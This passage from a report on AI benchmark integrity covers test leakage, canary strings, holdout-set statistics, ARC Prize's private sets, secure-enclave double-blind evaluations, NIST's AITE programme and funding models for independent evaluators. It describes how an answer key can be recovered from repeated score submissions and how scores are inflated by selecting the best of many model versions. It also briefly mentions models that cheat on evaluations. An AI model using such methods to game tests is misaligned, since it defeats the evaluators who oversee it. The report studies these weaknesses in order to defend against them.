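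Developers can copy test material from public sources without meaning to. An evaluator publishes a few examples, a blogger discusses them, and a program that collects web pages for training picks up the blog. If a page includes a canary string, a unique marker added to test material, a careful developer can filter the page out and the evaluator can search for it. The evaluator can also give a model the first few characters of the string. If the model completes it, the model was almost certainly trained on text containing the string.

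A canary string works only if copies of the questions include it. Someone who retypes a question, translates it or posts a screenshot won't include the string. It may also be missing from the developer's logs, because it usually sits in the test file, not in the question itself. And a model can learn the string from an article about canary strings without having seen any of the questions. The string helps a developer that wants to avoid copying test material by accident, but it gives little protection against anyone else.

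Withholding the answers limits the damage when questions leak. The developer would have to work out the answers before it could train on them, which is a lot of work if each takes a specialist several hours. But this protection weakens as models improve, because a developer can have its best model attempt a question a hundred times and keep the most common answer. Where a computer can check the result, as in a hacking challenge, the developer can simply keep an attempt that passes.

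### Learning from the scores

A developer can learn about a test from its scores alone. Suppose a contest has 250 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and entrants can see the questions but not the answers. The organisers reveal only an overall score. An entrant submits a full set of answers, then changes only the first one from A to B and submits again. If the score falls by 0.4 points, A was correct. If it rises by 0.4 points, B was correct. If it stays the same, the entrant tries C, and the score shows whether the answer is C or D. Finding the whole answer key this way takes at most 501 submissions.

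SecureBio reports only summary scores to stop developers from working on particular questions. Summary scores therefore protect a test only if the developer can't ask for many of them. Rounding the scores helps, and limiting the number of submissions helps more.

Most developers would have an easier method, which is to test many versions of a model and announce the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer (cited in Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Picking the best of many versions would also raise a score on a test with fixed questions, such as FrontierMath.

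ARC Prize tries to prevent this by refusing to act as a development tool. It runs each test once and doesn't average several attempts. In its 2025 public contest, entrants saw a running score on the semi-private puzzles, but ARC Prize calculated the final results on a different, fully private set. It reported those results once, after the contest had closed, and teams had to publish their code before receiving them. Tuning a program to the running score therefore helped an entrant only if the improvement carried over to the fully private puzzles.

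### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize sorts its puzzles by how many people and machines have been able to see them.

| Set | Who can see it | Use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | everyone | research and practice | developers can train on it |
| Semi-private | companies whose models ARC Prize tests over the internet | scores for leading commercial models | a company may keep or use the puzzles |
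| Private | a small number of trusted parties | final contest results | a trusted party may leak it |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on the two unpublished sets, and calls the private one "theoretically free from leakage". The scheme is weaker for the best-known commercial models. Their developers won't hand over the models, so ARC Prize has to send them puzzles from the semi-private set instead of using the safer private one.

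The organisation watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public puzzles, and a model trained on them should score higher on that set. If the gap shrinks over the years, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too, whereas in the usual test a large gap is the warning sign.

But the gap can also shrink because models have become good at both the public and semi-private puzzles. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored 98.5% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. Even a perfect public score would put the gap at only 1.5 points, so comparing the two scores is no longer a useful way to detect leaks in that version. ARC Prize's other defence is to release a new version roughly once a year, which replaces puzzles that companies' servers have received many times.

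ARC Prize accepts a new score for a program submitted by outside researchers only if its public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and semi-private sets weren't equally hard when they were made. ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles are easier than its semi-private ones, while ARC-AGI-3's are harder.

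The limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict. Suppose each set has 120 puzzles, as the fully private one does, and a program built without leaked puzzles solves 90% of such puzzles on average. Chance alone would give the difference between its two scores a standard error of 3.9 points, and the scores would differ by more than 3 points over 40% of the time. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of these sets closely, which should make such gaps less common, but a four-point gap would still be poor evidence of cheating.

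### How large a leak can a holdout set reveal?

A holdout set is the standard way to look for a leak from the outside. Suppose an evaluator has used 250 questions many times and kept another 50 hidden. A model can really answer 40% of such questions, but a fifth of the 250 have leaked and it always gets those right. With a for the model's true ability and c for the share that has leaked, its expected score on the exposed questions is:

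a + c(1 − a) = 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.52

The model gets all 50 leaked questions right and 80 of the other 200, which makes 130 out of 250, or 52%. On the hidden questions it should get 20 out of 50, or 40%. The leak has therefore raised its score by 12 points, enough to move it well up a ranking.

The evaluator, however, sees only two scores and has to decide whether the gap could be luck. Across both sets the model gets 150 of 300 questions right, so p, the overall share, is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is:

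√(p(1 − p) × (1/250 + 1/50)) = √(0.25 × 0.024) = 0.077, or 7.7 points

By the usual 5% standard, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 15 points here. If the true gap is 12 points, the observed gap would sometimes exceed 15 by chance, but the evaluator would miss the leak about two times out of three.

More hidden questions make the check more precise. In the table, only the number of hidden questions changes, while the 250 exposed questions and the leak stay the same.

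| Hidden questions | Standard error | Gap needed | Chance of detecting the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 points | 15.2 points | 34% |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 11.6 points | 53% |
| 250 | 4.5 points | 8.7 points | 78% |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 7.5 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 6.8 points | 95% |

The first few hundred hidden questions help most. After that, the main source of noise is the exposed set, which still has only 250 questions. Even with unlimited hidden questions, the evaluator could not detect a gap of less than about six points, which corresponds to a leak of one question in ten.

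An evaluator can also improve the check without buying new questions. If it divides the same 300 questions into two sets of 150, the gap it needs falls from 15.2 points to 11.3, and its chance of detecting the leak rises to about 55%. The main score becomes less precise, however, because only half the questions now contribute to it. Running each question several times also helps a little by averaging out the model's inconsistency, but it can't correct for chance differences between the questions in the two sets.

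Real leaks may be harder to find than this one. Even with 250 hidden questions, an evaluator would miss most gains of the size Singh measured. Larger models than Singh's may gain more from a leak. *Quantifying the effect of test set contamination on generative evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), which Trask and colleagues cite, found that score inflation grows with both the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

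Using a holdout set also exposes it. To score a commercial model on the hidden questions, the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers, where they face the same risks as the other questions. If an evaluator checks every new model this way, both sets will eventually be exposed, and there will be no gap between a model's scores on them. The evaluator could use a new batch of hidden questions for each check, but few evaluators could afford 250 new questions each time.

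### Gaps in real scores

The worked example closely resembles a real case. GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of 7.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance, but it could also come from a leak affecting one problem in six.

Poetiq, a company that built one of the leading systems for solving ARC puzzles, found that many language models do significantly worse on the unpublished "semi-private" puzzles than on the public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* calls contamination the likely cause. That may be right, but ARC Prize expects lower semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1 because those puzzles are harder. Only the part of the gap that difficulty doesn't explain is evidence of contamination. The best way to measure the effect of difficulty is to test a model that finished training before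 the public puzzles came out.

Safety filters can also create a gap. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI let a weaker Claude model answer the questions that Anthropic's filters had blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI marked those questions as wrong. A hidden set with more biology than the exposed set would therefore produce a large gap without a leak. More mistakes in the hidden set's answer key could do the same.

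In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with the model's result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its improvement over the older Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

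Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have bought or generated thousands of similar games without seeing any of the secret ones. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one unusual game may mean little, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. ARC Prize credits the model with better reasoning. Ning later agreed that the gains were broader than that game suggested, though still much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

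Both explanations could be partly true, and later scores don't settle the question. By September 2, less than six weeks after Opus 5's record, OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. That month, Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet 5.5, scored 72%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 10%, although it wasn't far behind most good models on ARC-AGI-1. This split could appear if only some companies had practised on this kind of game, or if the ability to explore an unfamiliar environment emerged suddenly in the strongest models. A leak of the semi-private games is also possible, but the scores could be explained without one.

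Comparing a test with an independent one, as Ning did, can detect whether models have practiced the test's format, which a holdout set from the same writers can't. But the two tests will differ in many other ways, so the result is harder to interpret. The most convincing evidence would come from choosing a holdout set at random before anyone used the test, then comparing how models from several companies did on the holdout and exposed questions. If only one company's models did better on the exposed questions, a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain it.

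### Bringing the model to the questions

An evaluator can avoid using the developer's servers if it has its own copy of the model. This is easy for models that anyone can download. For the others, the developer would have to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Developers who volunteer for sequestered testing under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* do submit their models. Companies with the most valuable models are reluctant to, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for it. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading company's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark secret.

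A secure enclave could let both sides keep their secrets. It is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts automatically, so that even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. The developer sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the results come out. OpenMined's free software, PySyft, organises this roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts it up. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no right to look inside.
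2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software that is running. The signature depends on a secret number that the manufacturer built into the chip, so nobody else should be able to forge it.
3. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If a single line of the software has changed, the two won't match.
4. Both parties upload their code and approve each other's. If one wants to hide part of its code, the software checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
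5. The developer's model and the evaluator's questions travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

OpenMined first tried this between two organisations, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used only public material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. It took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

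Google DeepMind's pilot in August 2026 was the first to use real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

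Trask and colleagues give no scores for either test. They report that the procedure worked from start to finish with a company's private model and another organisation's private questions. They describe no attempt to break in and read the prompts, so the pilot shows that the system can run but not how well it would resist an attack. All the authors work for organisations that took part, and half work for Google. OpenMined lists Google among the early funders of its software.

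Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) told the public in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator’s test prompts". The technical paper is more careful, and the best reason to take it seriously is that it describes the remaining gaps.

| Part of the system | What the design requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | The evaluator can read it, or the software restricts the hidden parts to safe operations. | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor restricted. AVERI knew this and accepted it. |
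| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public code and get the same fingerprint. | The code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds. |
| Signed fingerprint | Each party can check it without relying on the other. | Google's services signed and verified the report. |
| Chips | The parties trust the manufacturers. | The parties trusted Intel and Nvidia. |

Google also owned the cloud computer. An enclave is supposed to protect users from the computer's owner unless the owner and the chip manufacturer work together against them. But Google was also the developer, supplied code that nobody outside could fully inspect, and ran the service that verified the software. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though for less than in an ordinary test. On Google's normal servers, an engineer could keep the prompts by forgetting to turn off a log. The pilot gives good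 protection against such accidents, since Google would have had to plan a deception in advance to read the prompts, but much weaker protection against a determined developer.

The parties should be able to improve some of this easily by renting the enclave from a different cloud company and having an independent service check the fingerprint. Rewriting Google's model code so that outsiders can inspect it, or so that it uses only approved operations, is harder, and Trask and colleagues considered it too much engineering for this project. Even a perfect set-up would depend on hardware that may have flaws, since researchers have found ways to extract information from earlier secure chips, for instance by measuring how long operations take.

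Model size is a further obstacle. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them just to hold it. The processors would have to exchange data over encrypted connections, and the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model's design, which gives developers a reason to hesitate.

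If those problems can be solved, holdout sets may benefit most. A well-built enclave keeps questions hidden from the developer even after the test, so the evaluator can reuse the same 250 questions on one model after another. However, the developer would get only a score, and couldn't read the harmful answers it needs to fix unless the evaluator released them. An enclave also can't stop a contributor from reselling a question or an intruder from copying it from a supplier before the test begins.

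## Can governments, standards or pooled funds set better terms?

Epoch AI approached several other funders before it accepted OpenAI's terms for FrontierMath. Evaluators might not have to accept such terms if a government ran the test, a standard ruled out the worst ones, or developers paid into a fund they didn't control. Governments have begun running such tests and evaluators have written a standard, but the fund is still a proposal.

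### NIST's offer to data providers

NIST launched its sequestered testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It asks data providers for an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a meaningful task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). In return, it offers only its measurements of leading models, and it mentions no fee or authorship. This could suit a hospital or a fire service that wants to know which model works best on its images and can't easily run the test itself. A freelance virologist has no use for the scores, so the programme will probably attract institutions that already have data, much as CASP does.

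NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests. In each, the model receives text and images and replies in text.

| Subject | Skill tested | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | a basic step in tuning the devices | 641 | mean squared error |
| Human genome | checking places where a person's DNA differs from a reference | 10,000 | average error rate |
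| Public safety | recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

The genome test has 10,000 trials, four times the number of public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, to which nearly 1,000 people contributed. If the trials are independent, a percentage score on the genome test has a standard error of at most 0.5 points, compared with up to 2.8 points on SecureBio's virology test, which has 322 questions. Tests built from instrument or camera data can be larger because the data is produced in bulk, while someone has to think of each virology question.

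The programme started with results from a single model, an open-source one from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". NIST scheduled the evaluation period to start in August 2026. It posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a developer can't enter quietly and announce only a good score. Because the programme has so few tasks, NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on others.

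NIST keeps the test data and the models, and treats both as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that isn't secret but that staff must protect. However, the road map lists adequate security for operational data of this kind as a goal for the finished programme, so a police force thinking of lending such data should ask how much of that security already exists.

NIST's road map and FAQs don't cover who owns the data afterwards, or whether a provider may publish it or lend it to another evaluator. All participants must accept a participation agreement, which may settle these points.

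The published rules also don't stop a data provider from entering a model. NIST requires the data to be inaccessible "to others", so the provider can keep its own copy. A company that supplied data and entered a model could therefore train on the answers. CASP has the same gap, and NIST could close it in the same way, by leaving out a company's score on its own dataset. The damage would be limited to one test, because NIST lists the tests separately. NIST doesn't seem to object to double roles in general, since it invites organisations to contribute "data, and/or models" to a separate research consortium.

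AITE will stay small for some time. NIST eventually wants it to have hundreds of tasks, but in the first of four planned phases NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of new tests and models. It gives no dates for the phases. It will choose early data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects them to have.

### What only governments can supply

A private evaluator can hire virologists, but it can't pay someone to write down classified facts about nuclear weapons. AI developers may also lack the data or expertise to test for risks in classified areas, as their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), acknowledges in a report on third-party assessments.

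Anthropic says it put a version of Claude into a top-secret computing environment so that experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, could test it there. Most of Anthropic's staff presumably couldn't read those tests, so the agency gave the company a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing. The two then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early trials.

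This is a sensible answer to the problem of telling a developer what to repair without giving away the test, which Britain's AI Security Institute considers unresolved. But an outsider can't compare the list with the classified knowledge behind it, or judge whether the 96% came from easy examples.

Governments also need access to the models. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluate their models. Defense One describes this as part of a strategy of voluntary submissions, so the government still needs the developers' consent although it supplies the secret test material.

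Secure enclaves might eventually make it easier to test models on government secrets. According to MINT Research, the Google DeepMind staff behind the double-blind pilot expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. But the pilot ran on a cloud computer that belonged to the developer, and few security agencies would send classified questions to such a machine.

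Governments don't write all their own tests, so they can inherit their suppliers' conflicts of interest. Scale AI says it agreed to develop test methods with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models once and then share the results with institutes in several countries. Meta bought almost half of Scale a few months after the agreement. A government can deal with this by requiring suppliers to report changes of ownership and by reserving the right to end the contract.

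The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, also buys outside expertise, including biological tests from SecureBio. SecureBio licenses other tests to the companies the office regulates. This is a serious problem only if the two sets of questions overlap, because developers would then already have part of the regulator's test. The contract could prevent this by requiring new questions and forbidding SecureBio to license them to anyone else.

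The main drawback of a classified test is that only people with a security clearance can check it for mistakes, and few of them are likely to know how to build an AI test. Reviews of SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath found many faulty problems, and there is no reason to think that officials make fewer mistakes.

An agency could reduce this problem without declassifying anything. It could have a second cleared team answer the questions independently, or ask an allied government to review them. It could also publish the number of questions, how often the reviewers disagreed and how well cleared human experts scored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes public reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, and singles out Britain's institute as the most open.

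### What the guidance covers

Most test material isn't classified, and a common standard might be enough for it. Evaluators, developers and governments have each written guidance on outside testing.

| Guidance | Written by | Most relevant advice | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | independent evaluators | Payment must not depend on results, and developers must not control the work. | contributors' pay, ownership of questions and other customers, judging by SecureBio's summary |
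| Frontier Model Forum report, 2025 | the developers' industry body | Assessors need independence, expertise and good security. | who supplies and owns test material, and financial conflicts |
| OpenAI's playbook, 2026 | one developer | Evaluators should prefer private or newly made tasks. | supply, ownership, payment and conflicts |
| International network's guidance, 2026 | government institutes | Keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination. | how to build a test, and therefore how to obtain questions |

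AEF-1 is the most useful of these for judging an evaluator's independence. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025. They include METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, which took part in the Google DeepMind pilot. Another founder, the research non-profit Transluce, hosted the launch in San Diego and promised "a new standard for independent evaluations" in its invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*.

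SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes its practices under the standard's five headings: access, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information. It lists holdout sets, canary strings and the ban on training as practices it follows in addition to AEF-1. Another evaluator could therefore probably meet the standard without protecting its questions in any of these ways.

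AEF-1 also seems to allow quite different funding arrangements. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, while SecureBio sometimes asks developers to cover its costs. Readers therefore can't tell who paid for an evaluation just from knowing that the evaluator follows the standard.

The Frontier Model Forum report mostly describes what its member companies do or have considered. They bring in outsiders when they expect a useful result, for example to check their own work, try a different method or get expertise they lack. The report treats independence mainly as a matter of method, and even allows a company's own staff to carry out an "open-ended" assessment if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. This may well be a good way to find faults, but it doesn't address financial conflicts of interest.

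The report's advice on secrecy is one-sided too. It recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need and handle it securely, but it has no equivalent rule for developers that receive an assessor's questions.

OpenAI's playbook gives much better advice on measurement than on contracts. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for contamination, broken questions and models that cheat. OpenAI also wants anyone testing its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This could prevent unfairly low scores, but it makes it more important to know what OpenAI keeps from such a run. OpenAI does not promise in the playbook to delete evaluators' questions.

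*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance from the government institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for evaluators who use existing tests. It excludes expert judgement, trials with human participants, and hacking exercises in which a model acts as an agent. These are some of the most useful tests of dangerous abilities.

Even so, the network's advice increases the demand for secret questions. Evaluators have to experiment with prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and the network wants them to do this on different questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator with 300 questions who kept a quarter for the final score would have only 75, which would double the largest possible standard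 error from 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points. The network notes that evaluators with very large sets can use a smaller share for tuning, but expert-written tests are rarely that large.

Members of the network have discussed some of the missing subjects elsewhere. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, including the network's members, are well suited to keeping holdout sets. UK AISI reports that participants in an earlier network discussion did not settle how much evaluators should share.

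Developers have written mainly about protecting their models and getting accurate results, and evaluators about access and independence. Nobody seems to have written from the point of view of the people who supply the questions. A standard could easily help them by requiring every evaluator to tell contributors, before they start, who is paying, who will own their work and which developers will see it. Epoch AI's contributors would have benefited from this rule.

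### A fund that developers don't control

Disclosure wouldn't have given Epoch AI another source of money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the evaluators.

At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid between about $10 million and $50 million. At Epoch AI's top advertised rate of $1,000 a problem, the writers' fees for 300 FrontierMath problems would total $300,000, less than a thirtieth of the smallest contribution.

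Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund and evaluators to rotate between companies. They also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference. Because their fund would be voluntary, a developer that expected bad results could refuse to join.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would make payment compulsory. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

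1. A law requires developers to pay in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work.
3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job with a plan that states what they will test, how, and what access they need.
4. A committee chooses among them. The developer can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
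5. A separately governed administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

They also argue that evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Scale's service for finding and fixing models' weaknesses would probably break this rule, and SecureBio's sale of training data might too. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could have an interest in a new source of evaluation funding.

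The scheme has no specific budget for buying secret questions. It includes grants for shared methods and training, and would make their public-interest outputs available to everyone on equal terms. This is a good rule for software but would ruin a secret test. The fund could instead buy questions, own them and lend them to whichever evaluator wins a job. No developer would then own a test or have exclusive access to it. But one organisation would hold a large number of secrets, and the break-in at Mercor shows how much a single supplier can lose.

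Some evidence for pooled payment comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pool itself contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous.

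Brundage and colleagues are more cautious than either group of fund advocates. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They worry about clients paying their own auditors, and they list alternatives such as payment by insurers, regulators or business customers. But they recommend none of these because the evidence is still limited.

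Developers have power over evaluators even when no money changes hands, because they control access to the next model. A pooled fund would therefore solve only part of the problem unless it came with a right to test. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" when a company withholds information, so that the company couldn't pass by refusing access.

### Cost, capture and speed

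The direct cost of a fund is small for a company that spends billions on computing but could burden a start-up, so a sliding scale would help. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they profit from their products and know most about the risks. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. The administrative cost is harder to justify, because the full proposal needs bodies to license evaluators, certify their staff, validate their methods and settle disputes, and many of these bodies don't exist. A fund that only bought and stored test questions could start with a much smaller staff.

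Developers could also come to control a fund that is supposed to check them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the first money, which would give it a strong influence at the start. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, offers a partial precedent. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still depends on Meta for further payments. A compulsory levy would remove this dependence but give politicians more power.

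Governments have their own reasons for choosing what to test. The tasks that NIST (2026) lists under the US AI Action Plan include building national security tests and researching whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. That research may be useful, but the choice of subject is political. Having several funders and evaluators in different countries would protect against such influence better than relying on one supposedly neutral body, but there may not be enough experts to staff many of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models.

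Slowness is the most serious practical objection. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories. Britain's purchase of private hacking challenges took 13 months from the close of bidding to the contract's final end date. A committee that invited bids for every new model would often finish after the model was in use. It could avoid this by approving evaluators in advance, keeping a stock of unused questions and always having new ones on order.

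Laws take even longer. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills on independent evaluation lists no rule about who supplies or owns the test questions.

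Developers can move faster on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators may learn far more about a model than outsiders can. But if they run secret questions on the company's computers, they take the same risk as outside evaluators who send questions to a developer. They may also find it harder to refuse when a colleague asks to see the questions the model got wrong.
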